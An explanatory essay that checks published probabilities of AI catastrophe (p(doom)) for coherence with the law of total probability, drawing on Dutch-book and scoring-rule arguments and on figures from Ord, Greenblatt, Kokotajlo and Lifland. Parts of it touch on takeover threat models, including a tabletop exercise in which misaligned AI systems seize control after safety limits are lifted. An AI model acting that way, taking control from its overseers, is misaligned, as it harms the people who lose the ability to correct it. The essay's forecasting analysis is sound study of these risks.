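# Checking a probability of AI catastrophe against the same person's conditional estimates

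## What does the law of total probability require of a catastrophe estimate?

Many researchers, company heads and commentators have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence will lead to catastrophe, often called p(doom). By catastrophe, some mean human extinction, others mean humans permanently losing control of their future, and a few mean something broader. We call this estimate the headline figure. It is unconditional, meaning that it already takes into account every way the future might go.

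Often the same person also gives conditional estimates. A conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe if a given scenario happens, such as governments agreeing to slow AI development or very capable systems arriving within a few years. The law of total probability requires the headline figure to equal the average of the conditional estimates, each weighted by how likely the person thinks its scenario is. Checking this takes simple arithmetic and no knowledge of AI.

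### Degrees of belief and the law

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that every p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something given their evidence. A television viewer who hears a market strategist put the chance that AI destroys humanity by mid-century at 50/50 may easily take the figure for something more objective.

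In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied degrees of belief to prices. Let D stand for catastrophe, under a stated definition and by a stated date, and suppose a ticket pays 1 unit if D happens and nothing otherwise. A person's probability for D is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so a headline figure of 10% is a price of 0.10. These prices must obey a few rules, which the philosopher Skyrms sets out in *Coherence*. No price is negative, and a ticket on something certain costs 1. If two outcomes cannot both happen, a ticket that pays if either one happens costs the sum of their separate prices.

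The conditional probability of D given a scenario S is the share of S's probability in which D also happens:

P(D | S) = P(D and S) / P(S)

The ratio is defined only when P(S) is above zero. Someone who gives a scenario zero probability therefore has no conditional estimate for it in this sense, but doesn't need one, because the scenario would have no weight in the average.

A partition is a list of scenarios of which exactly one must come true. The simplest kind has two scenarios, such as "there is a coordinated slowdown" and "there is no coordinated slowdown". The probability a person gives to each scenario is its scenario weight, and the weights in a partition add up to 100%.

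The law now takes two lines. Since exactly one scenario s on the list comes true, any catastrophe happens together with exactly one of them, and the probabilities add:

P(D) = Σ P(D and s)

By the definition of conditional probability, each P(D and s) equals P(D | s) × P(s), so:

P(D) = Σ P(D | s) P(s)

The law requires a person's overall probability of catastrophe to equal the sum of their conditional estimates, each weighted by the probability of its condition. Suppose a person thinks catastrophe has a probability of 5% if there is a coordinated slowdown and 40% if there is not, and gives the slowdown a 50% chance. The weighted sum is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.225, so their overall probability must be 22.5%. Counting outcomes in 200 equally likely futures gives the same result. A slowdown happens in 100 of them, and 5 of those end in catastrophe. Of the 100 without a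 slowdown, 40 end in catastrophe. That makes 45 catastrophes in 200 futures, or 22.5%.

The plain average of 5% and 40% gives the same answer here only because the weights are equal. With an 80% chance of a slowdown, the overall estimate must be 12%; with a 20% chance, it must be 33%. The overall estimate must lie between 5% and 40% whatever the weights, so a partial check is possible even for people who never state theirs.

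If the person in the example gives a headline figure of 10%, it differs from the weighted sum by 12.5 percentage points, far more than rounding could explain. The four figures are incoherent, meaning that they cannot all belong to one assignment of probabilities.

### When the comparison is fair

An apparent breach of the law shows an inconsistency only if the figures are estimates for the same question and come from the same person. If one researcher's headline figure is 10% and a colleague's conditional estimates average out at 22.5%, the two disagree, but neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

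The four estimates must also date from the same time. A person who said 10% three years ago and gives the three other figures today may have changed their mind. Skyrms notes that de Finetti's argument, discussed below, concerns conditional and unconditional probabilities held at one time.

How opinions should change with new evidence is a separate question, with its own argument. If the person in the example learned only that governments had signed a slowdown agreement, their headline figure should drop from 22.5% to 5%. This change would not make their estimates incoherent.

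The overall estimate and the conditional estimates must refer to the same outcome over the same period. Someone can consistently hold a 10% probability of human extinction and a 22.5% probability that humans lose control of their future, because people could lose control and still be alive. Comparing the extinction figure with conditional estimates for loss of control would therefore show a gap even though the person made no error. Similarly, a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2040 is consistent with conditional estimates for catastrophe by 2100 that average 22.5%, because the longer period leaves more time for a catastrophe to happen.

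Lastly, the scenarios have to be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. "There is a coordinated slowdown" and "highly capable AI arrives before 2035" could both come true, or neither could. A person might put the slowdown at 50% and early arrival at 60%, and estimate the probability of catastrophe at 5% given a slowdown and 40% given early arrival. Multiplying and adding yields 26.5%, but that number is meaningless because it counts futures with both twice and omits futures with neither. "A binding global treaty" and "an unrestrained race" exclude each other well enough, but they leave out the half-measures in between, where much of the person's probability may lie. The safest partition is a scenario and its negation, with the scenario defined the same way in both.

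### Why a breach is a fault

The classic argument that a person's estimates should add up, even if they are only opinions, is that somebody who traded at figures that failed a fair comparison would lose money whatever happened. In Skyrms's example, a bookmaker prices a ticket on the horse Stewball at one ounce of gold, a ticket on Molly at one ounce, and a ticket on "Stewball or Molly" at four. A customer who buys the two separate tickets and sells back the combined one is two ounces up before the race starts. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

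Conditional estimates need a bet that can be called off. Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* describes de Finetti's conditional bet, in which the bettor wins, the bettor loses, or the bet is called off because the condition failed. If someone pays 0.05 units for a bet on catastrophe given a slowdown, they receive 1 unit if there is a slowdown and then a catastrophe. They lose the 0.05 if there is a slowdown and no catastrophe, and get it back if there is no slowdown.

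This bet also explains why conditional probability has to be the ratio given above. Holding the bet is equivalent to holding a ticket on "slowdown and catastrophe" and having sold 0.05 of a ticket on "slowdown". For the two to have the same value, the price of the joint ticket must be 0.05 times the price of the slowdown ticket, or 0.025 in the example. So the second line of the derivation, like the first, follows from consistent pricing.

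Now take the person who says 10%, while holding to 5%, 40% and an even chance of a slowdown. An opponent makes four trades with them, each at the person's own price. The opponent

1. buys a catastrophe ticket for 0.10;
2. sells the bet on catastrophe given a slowdown for 0.05;
3. sells the bet on catastrophe given no slowdown for 0.40;
4. buys a ticket that pays 0.35 if there is a slowdown, for 0.175.

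There are four ways things can turn out, and the opponent's gains and losses are as follows.

| Outcome | Trade 1 | Trade 2 | Trade 3 | Trade 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, catastrophe | +0.90 | −0.95 | 0 | +0.175 | +0.125 |
| Slowdown, no catastrophe | −0.10 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.175 | +0.125 |
| No slowdown, catastrophe | +0.90 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.175 | +0.125 |
| No slowdown, no catastrophe | −0.10 | 0 | +0.40 | −0.175 | +0.125 |

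The opponent gains 0.125 in every row, which equals the gap. If catastrophe comes, the opponent collects 1 on the first trade and pays out 1 on whichever conditional bet is still on, so the two payments cancel. The opponent has taken in 0.05 if there is a slowdown and 0.40 if there is not, and the fourth trade evens out that difference of 0.35.

For any headline figure h, conditional estimates a and b, and weight w on the first scenario, the opponent's sure gain is aw + b(1 − w) − h. If h is higher than the weighted sum, the opponent reverses all four trades, which would gain 0.075 against someone who said 30%. At a headline figure of 22.5% the gain is zero, and no other choice of bets would guarantee a profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the general result to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved independently in 1955 that prices that obey the probability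 rules cannot lead to a sure loss from a finite set of bets.

### Bets that nobody could collect

An obvious objection in the case of AI is that nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will be extinct. Even a person certain of extinction would have no reason to buy a ticket that pays out after everyone is dead, so the price they would actually pay reveals little about what they believe.

Having the optimist pay first partly solves this problem. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes such a wager. Caplan, an economist, gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. Caplan had made a similar bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity. The optimist can collect on these bets because repayment is due only if the world survives. Someone who valued money equally now and in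 2030 would break even on Colburn's terms at a 50% probability of doom. But people differ in how much they prefer money now, so the terms are only a rough guide to anyone's belief. The called-off bets would be even harder to arrange, because the refund due when the condition fails would have to be paid before any catastrophe.

The better reply is that the betting argument doesn't need a real wager. Ramsey thought the trouble with incoherent figures was that a person who held them would choose differently depending on how someone described the options. For Skyrms, the cunning bettor is a "dramatic device" that shows this deeper inconsistency. If the trouble were lost money, two objections would defeat the argument. A person can always decline to bet, or may never meet an opponent able to exploit them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a friendly bookmaker could run the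 same bets in reverse and give the incoherent person a sure profit.

In the running example, the person puts two different values on the same claim, which pays 1 unit if there is a catastrophe. They can acquire it by buying the catastrophe ticket, which they value at 0.10, or by buying both conditional bets. The two bets together cost 0.05 if there is a slowdown and 0.40 if there is not, which is an expected cost of 0.225 by the person's own probabilities. These values are inconsistent even if no one ever offers the person a bet.

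This reading has assumptions of its own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveler who has four dollars and needs two for the bus might reasonably accept either of two two-dollar bets but not both, so values do not always add up across bets. Skyrms answers that the payoffs should be in units of utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person, which add up by construction. This also removes the problem that a prize is worthless after extinction, but only by stipulation, and a critic may fairly say that the argument now depends on a whole theory of utility. The encyclopedia concludes that, given idealized links between belief and valuation, incoherence is a defect in how a person evaluates options, but that it takes a further argument to call it irrational. Its most sympathetic cases of incoherence involve people who cannot see that some difficult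 statement is a logical truth, whereas checking a catastrophe estimate takes only a sum of two products, which is hardly so difficult.

### Accuracy instead of money

*Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* recounts de Finetti's worry that people offering bets would shade their prices according to what they expected their opponent to do. He therefore devised a second test, which has no opponent. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and penalizes each figure by the square of its distance from that number. A 10% forecast of catastrophe receives a penalty of 0.9², or 0.81, if the catastrophe happens and 0.1², or 0.01, if it does not. A conditional estimate is penalized only if its condition comes true. A set of figures fails the test if some other set has a lower total penalty whatever happens.

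The penalty is squared so that people expect to do best by stating what they really think. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, work through the case of someone whose real probability is 60%. That person expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, they would expect 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.47 for saying 65%, so they would do better to exaggerate. Scoring rules under which people expect to do best by being honest are called proper, and squared error is one of many.

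Predd and colleagues proved that, under every continuous proper rule, for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and that no coherent set can be improved on in this way. They credit de Finetti with beginning this line of work, and the philosopher James Joyce used it to defend the probability rules in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). For squared error, the result can be explained geometrically. A list of probabilities is a point in space, and each possible outcome is a corner point made of zeros and ones. The coherent lists fill the solid with those corners. Moving from a point outside the solid to the nearest point in it reduces the distance to every corner, and therefore the penalty in every outcome. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, add that the improvement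 is at least as large as the original list's distance from the coherent ones, using the distance measure that corresponds to the scoring rule.

That theorem concerns unconditional probabilities. Schervish and colleagues extended it to sets that include conditional estimates, like the ones here. They also found that the result is limited for discontinuous scoring rules, because the only sets that score better than an incoherent set in every possible outcome may themselves be incoherent.

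For the person who says 10%, one coherent rival gives a slowdown 52%, puts catastrophe at 2.5% with a slowdown and 32.5% without, and has a headline figure of 16.9%. The total squared errors compare like this:

| Outcome | 10% headline, incoherent | 16.9% headline, coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, catastrophe | 1.963 | 1.872 |
| Slowdown, no catastrophe | 0.263 | 0.260 |
| No slowdown, catastrophe | 1.420 | 1.417 |
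| No slowdown, no catastrophe | 0.420 | 0.405 |

The rival has a lower penalty in every row, though some of the margins are thin, and we can know this before anything has happened. The comparison doesn't require anyone to bet or to survive to do the scoring, since the penalties only measure how far the figures are from the truth. A critic can still reject proper scoring rules and use plain distance instead, but then people can expect to score better by misstating their own opinions.

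The theorem guarantees that some coherent set of estimates has a lower penalty than the incoherent set in every outcome, but other coherent sets can do worse. If the person raises the headline figure to 22.5% and keeps the other three figures, the set becomes coherent. But if there is a slowdown and no catastrophe, its penalty is 0.303, compared with 0.263 for the original set.

The check also cannot show which of two coherent forecasters is closer to the truth, which would take evidence about AI itself. Suppose a second person also gives a slowdown an even chance but puts catastrophe at 0.5% with one and 4% without, for a headline figure of 2.25%. This person passes, and so does the one who says 22.5%, a figure ten times as high. The higher estimates will prove closer to the truth if catastrophe comes, and the lower ones if it does not. *One Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026) makes the general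 point by distinguishing the probability law a forecaster uses to form estimates from the one that governs what actually happens. Coherence relates the estimates to the first law, given the information held at the time, and does not make the two laws agree.

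## What can be checked when some of the figures are missing?

Most people who publish a headline figure add only one or two conditional estimates, and few say how likely they think each scenario is. Without those probabilities, readers can't calculate the weighted sum. But the law of total probability still rules out some combinations of figures, and readers can often use it to calculate a figure the person never stated.

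### The range test

Suppose someone gives a conditional estimate for every scenario in a partition but no weights. Their headline figure must lie between the lowest and the highest of those estimates. To see why, call the lowest m and the highest M. Replacing every estimate with m can only lower the weighted sum, and replacing every estimate with M can only raise it:

Σ m P(s) ≤ Σ P(D | s) P(s) ≤ Σ M P(s)

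Since the weights add up to 1, the left side is just m and the right side is just M. The middle is the headline figure P, by the law, so:

m ≤ P ≤ M

In the slowdown example, where the person estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe with a slowdown and 40% without one, the headline figure can be exactly 40% only if they give the slowdown a probability of zero.

Without the weights, no stricter test is possible. Any figure between m and M is consistent with some set of weights, so passing doesn't show that a person is coherent. The test also rules out fewer figures as the estimates move apart. Someone who says 1% in one scenario and 95% in the other could give almost any headline figure and still pass.

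If an estimate is missing, the test cannot show that a person's figures are inconsistent, but it can limit what the missing estimate could be. For example, someone who puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 40%, and gives only the conditional estimate of 5% if there is a slowdown, must think catastrophe is at least 40% likely without a slowdown to be consistent.

The estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) suit this test. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes five plans, each requiring less political will than the one before. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. Under Plan D, a small team inside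 a company does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

Anyone who holds these estimates must put the overall risk of takeover between 7% and 75%. That range excludes very little, but choosing a total within it also limits the weights on the plans. Let T be the overall risk, and let w_A and w_E be the weights on Plans A and E. Plan E has a risk of 75% and the other four plans have a risk of at least 7% each, so T must be at least 0.75w_E + 0.07(1 − w_E), which rearranges to w_E ≤ (T − 0.07)/0.68. Similarly, Plan A has a risk of 7% and the others have a risk of at most 75% each, so w_A ≤ (0.75 − T)/0.68.

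| Overall takeover risk | Largest possible weight on Plan E | Largest possible weight on Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 96% |
| 20% | 19% | 81% |
| 30% | 34% | 66% |
| 40% | 49% | 51% |
| 50% | 63% | 37% |
| 60% | 78% | 22% |

So a person with these conditional estimates and a total of 20% can assign at most a 19% chance to a world with almost no safety effort. For Greenblatt, the limits on Plan E are probably the ones that matter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Greenblatt writing in 2026 that a similar international plan, also called Plan A, "isn't likely to happen". A low weight on Plan A is well within most of the limits in the last column.

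The plans also aren't a strict partition, because their definitions leave gaps between them. For instance, a lead of ten months is too long for Plan C but too short for Plan B.

### Implied weights

With only two scenarios, the headline figure and the two conditional estimates determine the weights exactly. Let p₁ be the estimate if a scenario happens, p₂ the estimate if it does not, and w the weight on the scenario. Then P = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂, and solving for w gives:

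w = (p₂ − P) / (p₂ − p₁)

The person in the earlier example gave a 5% probability of catastrophe with a slowdown, 40% without one, and 10% overall. Those figures imply an 86% probability of a slowdown (0.30/0.35), but the person had said 50%. If they had never stated that probability, their other three figures would have been consistent. A reader could still ask whether they think a slowdown is 86% likely, and the person might well decide that they don't and that 10% was too low.

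If the implied weight is below 0% or above 100%, the headline figure fails the range test. If the two conditional estimates are equal, the formula divides by zero. The scenario then makes no difference to the risk, so the headline figure must equal both estimates, and the weight could be anything.

The implied weight is also imprecise when the two conditional estimates are close together. If someone's conditional estimates are 10% and 15% and their overall estimate is 12%, the implied weight on the condition with the 10% estimate is 60%. But if the 12% is rounded to the nearest percentage point, the weight could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. In the slowdown example, where the conditional estimates are 35 points apart, the same half-point of rounding changes the weight by less than 1.5 points.

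Some people say only how many times worse things would be without the scenario. If the risk without it is k times the headline figure, we can still find a minimum weight. The futures without the scenario contribute kP(1 − w) to the headline figure. That contribution cannot be more than P itself, so 1 − w is at most 1/k, and:

w ≥ 1 − 1/k

P has dropped out, so the result is the same for optimists and pessimists.

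The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates are of this sort. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at one in six over the next hundred years. This estimate allows for people recognizing the danger and acting on it. If humanity carried on as it is, Ord thinks the risk would be about twice as high, or one in three. So k is 2, and Ord must think humanity is at least as likely as not to change course.

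The probability of changing course would be exactly 50% only if changing course removed the risk completely. If a 5% risk remained, that probability would have to be 59%, and if a 10% risk remained, it would have to be 71%.

This depends on one in six being an average over both possibilities. If it were instead conditional on humanity taking the danger seriously, the headline figure would lie between one in six and one in three. Ord's wording favors the average. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* quotes him giving one in six as "the chance we don't get through the next hundred years", with no condition attached.

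Both of Ord's figures cover every cause of existential catastrophe, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) attributes about 10 percentage points of the total to AI. Comparing that 10% with the one in three would imply that Ord gives a change of course at least a 70% chance. That would be 20 points higher than the minimum implied by his two totals, but only because it compares the risk from AI alone with the risk from all causes. Ord's estimates don't show how much of the AI risk would go away if humanity changed course.

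### A floor and a ceiling

Others give one conditional estimate p and its weight w, and leave out what they expect otherwise. Let q be the missing estimate, for all the other futures taken together. The law says that P = wp + (1 − w)q, and q has to be between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives a floor and a ceiling:

wp ≤ P ≤ wp + (1 − w)

The range of possible headline figures has a width of 1 − w, where w is the probability of the scenario with a known conditional estimate, so the test is stricter when that scenario is likely. For example, a person might put catastrophe at 5% if there is a slowdown but give no estimate for the case without one. If they give the slowdown a 90% chance, their headline figure must be between 4.5% and 14.5%. With a 10% chance of a slowdown, the range is 0.5% to 90.5%.

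When the person does state a headline figure, we can solve for the missing estimate:

q = (P − wp) / (1 − w)

An answer above 1 means that the headline figure is over the ceiling, and a negative one means that it is below the floor.

If only the weight w is missing, we can also find a limit on it. Suppose the headline figure P is higher than the conditional estimate p. The scenario contributes w(1 − p) to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the total chance of avoiding it is 1 − P, so w is at most (1 − P)/(1 − p).

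### Kokotajlo's estimates for Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo has given enough figures to apply these checks. He is a former OpenAI researcher and the executive director of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. The nonprofit's *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote with five others and which came out in July 2026, recommends a plan that it also calls Plan A. Under this plan, the US and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance, and nearly all AI research becomes public. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. The AI Futures Project describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

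In 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded that month, Kokotajlo put the chance of "total catastrophe" at about 15% even if the world follows Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks the plan would most likely fail because regulators approve dangerous AI systems by mistake, probably early on. The next most likely failure is that the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo recalled that the plan's authors put the probability of Plan A "or something like it" at between 5% and 20%.

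If someone gives the plan a 20% chance of being carried out, and catastrophe a 15% chance if it is, their overall probability of catastrophe must be between 3% and 83%. A headline figure of 90% would be inconsistent with those two estimates, even if they were certain of catastrophe without the plan. If they give the plan only a 5% chance, the range widens to between 0.75% and 95.75%, and the test is nearly useless.

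Kokotajlo's best-known headline figure is 70%, which he gave the New York Times in June 2024 as the chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a column for a Japanese consultancy, still describes it as the figure Kokotajlo has cited in interviews. But the 70% is two years older than Plan A, and Kokotajlo may have changed his mind since. So this table assumes a 15% risk with the plan and shows what the risk without it would have to be for several headline figures.

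| Headline figure | Risk without Plan A, if the plan has a 5% chance | Risk without Plan A, if the plan has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 59% |
| 60% | 62% | 71% |
| 70% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 83% | 96% |
| 90% | 94% | impossible |

If Kokotajlo's overall figure is still 70%, he must think that catastrophe is 73% to 84% likely without Plan A. That fits his statements to 80,000 Hours that AI systems were more likely than not to turn on us under current conditions and that, all things considered, he did not expect anyone to solve the problem in time. But "more likely than not" would fit 55% just as well, so the agreement is weak evidence that 70% is still his figure.

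The 73% to 84% range is an average over every future without Plan A, so it isn't an estimate of what happens if companies keep racing. Those futures include an all-out race, a complete shutdown of AI development, and many cases in which AI advances too quickly for the plan to take effect in time. In the scenario, the US and China make their deal in 2029, but Kokotajlo gives an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

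Learning that governments had agreed to the plan would also be evidence about what the world is like, so the difference between 84% and 15% doesn't measure how much good the plan would do, either.

Even without the authors' estimates of how likely Plan A is, the 70% and the 15% would limit its probability to 0.30/0.85, or about 35%. The authors' highest estimate is well below that.

### Do the estimates describe the same plan?

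The 15% is for Plan A, while the 5% to 20% is for Plan A or something like it. Looser versions of the plan could well be more dangerous. Kokotajlo's group has run about ten tabletop exercises in which players start from an informal US–China agreement on something like Plan A. In one, the players limited computing power but did not make research transparent, and alignment work made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI systems took over. Kokotajlo recalled something like this happening roughly twice.

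Suppose the risk across all such plans were 30%, double Kokotajlo's estimate for the plan itself. With a headline figure of 70% and a weight of 20%, the risk in all other futures would have to be 80% instead of 84%.

Hamamoto examines a supplement to *AI 2040* in which five of the authors, including Kokotajlo, give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance, not 5% to 20%. The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A range from 70% to 81%, which implies a takeover risk of 19% to 30%. Even the low end of that range is higher than the 15% for total catastrophe. If every takeover is a total catastrophe, the same person cannot consistently hold both estimates, because a takeover cannot be more likely than a total catastrophe.

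Kokotajlo was clearly quoting from memory, and he added that different people had different answers, so the 15% may be a rough recollection of somebody else's estimate. He may also think that humanity could come through some takeovers tolerably well. The choice of figures makes little difference here. With a 70% headline figure and the supplement's ranges, the formula gives a risk of 71% to 79% without the plan. When a scenario has a weight of 15%, a ten-point error in its conditional estimate changes the calculated risk for all other futures by less than two points.

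### Adding the other plans

Plan A has so little weight that most of a 70% headline figure has to come from other scenarios. Hamamoto reports some individual authors' estimates for two of the alternatives in *AI 2040*, and these narrow the range a good deal. Under Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and devote a small share of their resources to safety. Under Plan C, the leading lab gives up part of its lead to work on safety.

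With several scenarios, we add up the products that we have and let the remaining futures be either perfectly safe or certain to end in catastrophe:

Σ wᵢpᵢ ≤ P ≤ Σ wᵢpᵢ + (1 − Σ wᵢ)

Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 30% chance and puts the risk of takeover under it at 90%. Greenblatt, also an author of *AI 2040*, gives it 28% and puts the risk at 45%. Under Plan C, Kokotajlo puts the risk at roughly 70% and Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Hamamoto gives the authors' probability for Plan C only as a range, 10% to 20%. The table uses 10%, which allows the widest range of possible headline figures.

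| | Plan D's contribution | Plan C's contribution | Floor for takeover | Ceiling for takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 27 points | 7 points | 34% | 94% |
| Greenblatt | 12.6 points | 2 points | 15% | 77% |

An overall takeover risk of 30% would be inconsistent with Kokotajlo's other estimates, and 80% would be inconsistent with Greenblatt's. They agree almost exactly on how likely a race is but disagree on how it would end, and that disagreement alone accounts for about 14 points of difference between their floors.

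When an estimate is missing, knowing its range is enough to calculate a minimum for the overall probability. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, considers Plan D most likely and gives it a 50% chance. He agrees with Kokotajlo that the risk under Plan C is roughly 70%. The authors' estimates of the risk under Plan D range from Greenblatt's 45% to Kokotajlo's 90%, so Larsen's must be at least 45%. Plan D therefore adds at least 22.5 percentage points to his overall probability and Plan C adds about 7, for a minimum of about 29.5%.

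If Kokotajlo's headline figure is still 70%, he must put the average risk of the futures outside Plans A, C and D at between 61% and 76%, depending on the weights of Plans A and C. These futures include stronger domestic regulation, sabotage of China's AI program and a worldwide shutdown. That view is coherent but gloomy, since at least some of these options would allow more time than Plan C.

The calculation probably overstates the gloom, because the 70% covers more than takeover. *AI 2040* also counts an irreversible concentration of power as a disastrous outcome, and a few people could bring that about with AI systems that obeyed them perfectly. Including those cases would raise the risks under Plans C and D, so less of the 70% would have to come from elsewhere. A minimum calculated for takeover still holds for any broader outcome that includes it, but the maximum may not, because other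 kinds of catastrophe could push the total above it.

Greenblatt's later estimates can also stand in for the values missing from the earlier range of 7% to 75%. The plans match only loosely. For example, the US government secures a lead in the 2025 version of Plan B but sabotages China in the 2026 version. Plans C and D are similar in both years, though, so their later risks of 20% and 45% can be used here, on the assumption that Plans A and B are no riskier than Plan C. For the overall takeover risk to be 40%, Plans D and E would then need a combined probability of at least 36%. If Plan E had no chance of happening, Plan D would need at least 80%. If Plan D had the 28% probability that Greenblatt gave its counterpart in 2026, Plan E would need at least 24%.

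## Which published forecasts give enough figures for a full check?

Few people have published every figure a full check needs: the headline figure, all the conditional estimates and all the weights. The best example is a 2022 forum comment. Two formal studies involved far more work but mostly collected fewer of these figures.

### Lifland's five arrival periods

In September 2022 Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, started *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked readers how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived in each of five periods. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Lifland also gave his own answers and a rough probability that AGI would arrive in each period.

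| AGI arrives | Catastrophe if it arrives then | Probability of that period | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65 points |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80 points |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40 points |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50 points |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10 points |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% |

Lifland had put the overall risk at about 50%. He multiplied his conditional estimates himself and said the result was consistent with his original guess.

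The match is less impressive than it looks, because Lifland had the 50% before he chose the other figures. He had reached it by dividing up the futures that go well: 10% in which alignment turns out to be fairly easy, 20% in which hard technical work solves it, and 20% in which technical work succeeds with a lot of help from governance and coordination. These are probabilities of separate ways to reach a good outcome, so they add up without weights and leave 50% for catastrophe. He then translated the same intuitions "very roughly" into the five conditional estimates, so although the figures are coherent, they are not two independent routes to the same answer.

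The scenarios are also a little loosely defined. One reader asked which definition of AGI Lifland had in mind, and a stricter definition would shift probability to later periods. The last period has to include futures in which AGI never arrives, or the scenarios don't cover every possibility.

Since each estimate is five points lower than the one before, the sum is easy to rearrange. Number the periods from 1 to 5 and let k be the average period number under a person's weights. Then:

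headline figure = 70% − 5k percentage points

Lifland's weights give an average of 3.91 and therefore a headline figure of 50.45%. Any choice of weights gives a figure between 45% and 65%. Someone who expected AGI much sooner might give the five periods weights of 0%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, for an average of 2.8 and a headline figure of 56%. Raising the chance of AGI before 2030 from 9% to 50% therefore adds less than six percentage points. On these estimates, people who disagree about when AGI will come have little reason to disagree about the overall risk.

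The first period has now passed, and removing it barely changes the headline figure. The remaining periods contribute 49.8 percentage points and have a combined weight of 99%, so the new figure is 49.8/0.99, or 50.3%. This assumes that Lifland learned nothing else in the meantime, which is clearly false.

Lifland's weights, at least, are out of date. In 2022 they implied about an even chance of AGI by 2050. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works on timelines, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Someone who expects that milestone so soon would probably no longer give AGI a 9% chance of arriving before 2030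 and a 38% chance of arriving after 2060, even though AGI may come well after the milestone.

One online list of p(doom) figures puts Lifland's at roughly 35% to 40%, which is below all five of his old conditional estimates. By the range test, a change in timelines alone could not have produced a total that low, and earlier arrival would have raised it. If he arrived at the figure after 2022, he must therefore have lowered at least one conditional estimate, unless he now has a narrower kind of catastrophe in mind.

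### Respondents who gave no weights

Dozens of other people answered the poll, but their votes recorded only their conditional estimates. Greenblatt's were 73, 53, 41, 30 and 28%. Without weights, any headline figure from 28% to 73% is consistent with them. We can still calculate the headline figure a respondent would need to give to be consistent if they shared Lifland's weights or held the earlier timelines just described.

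| Respondent | Estimates for the five periods | Possible headline figures | With Lifland's weights | With weights of 0, 50, 30, 10 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 65, 60, 55, 50, 45% | 45% to 65% | 50% | 56% |
| Greenblatt | 73, 53, 41, 30, 28% | 28% to 73% | 35% | 45% |
| Kokotajlo | 95, 90, 75, 50, 50% | 50% to 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Quintin Pope | 7, 6, 5, 4, 4% | 4% to 7% | 4% | 5% |

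The missing weights hardly matter for Pope, one of the most optimistic respondents, because a headline figure of 10% would have been inconsistent with his conditional estimates whatever he thought about timelines. Kokotajlo's total, however, differs by 17 points between the two sets of weights. Earlier arrival of AGI doesn't raise every respondent's total. A respondent with the username matthew.vandermerwe put the risk at 28% if AGI came before 2025 and 63% if it came after 2060.

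Kokotajlo's 2022 answers can also be compared with the 70% he gave in 2024. Among the periods that haven't passed, his lowest estimate is 50% and his highest is 90%, for arrival between 2025 and 2030. If w is the weight on those years, his total must be at least 0.90w + 0.50(1 − w), so a total of 70% requires w to be no more than 50%. By 2026 he gave an even chance that AI would have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If he expects AGI to follow quickly, w is already at or above that limit. The figures span four years, so this isn't a contradiction, but he has probably either lowered some of the 2022 estimates or moved above 70%.

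### Asking for three figures out of four

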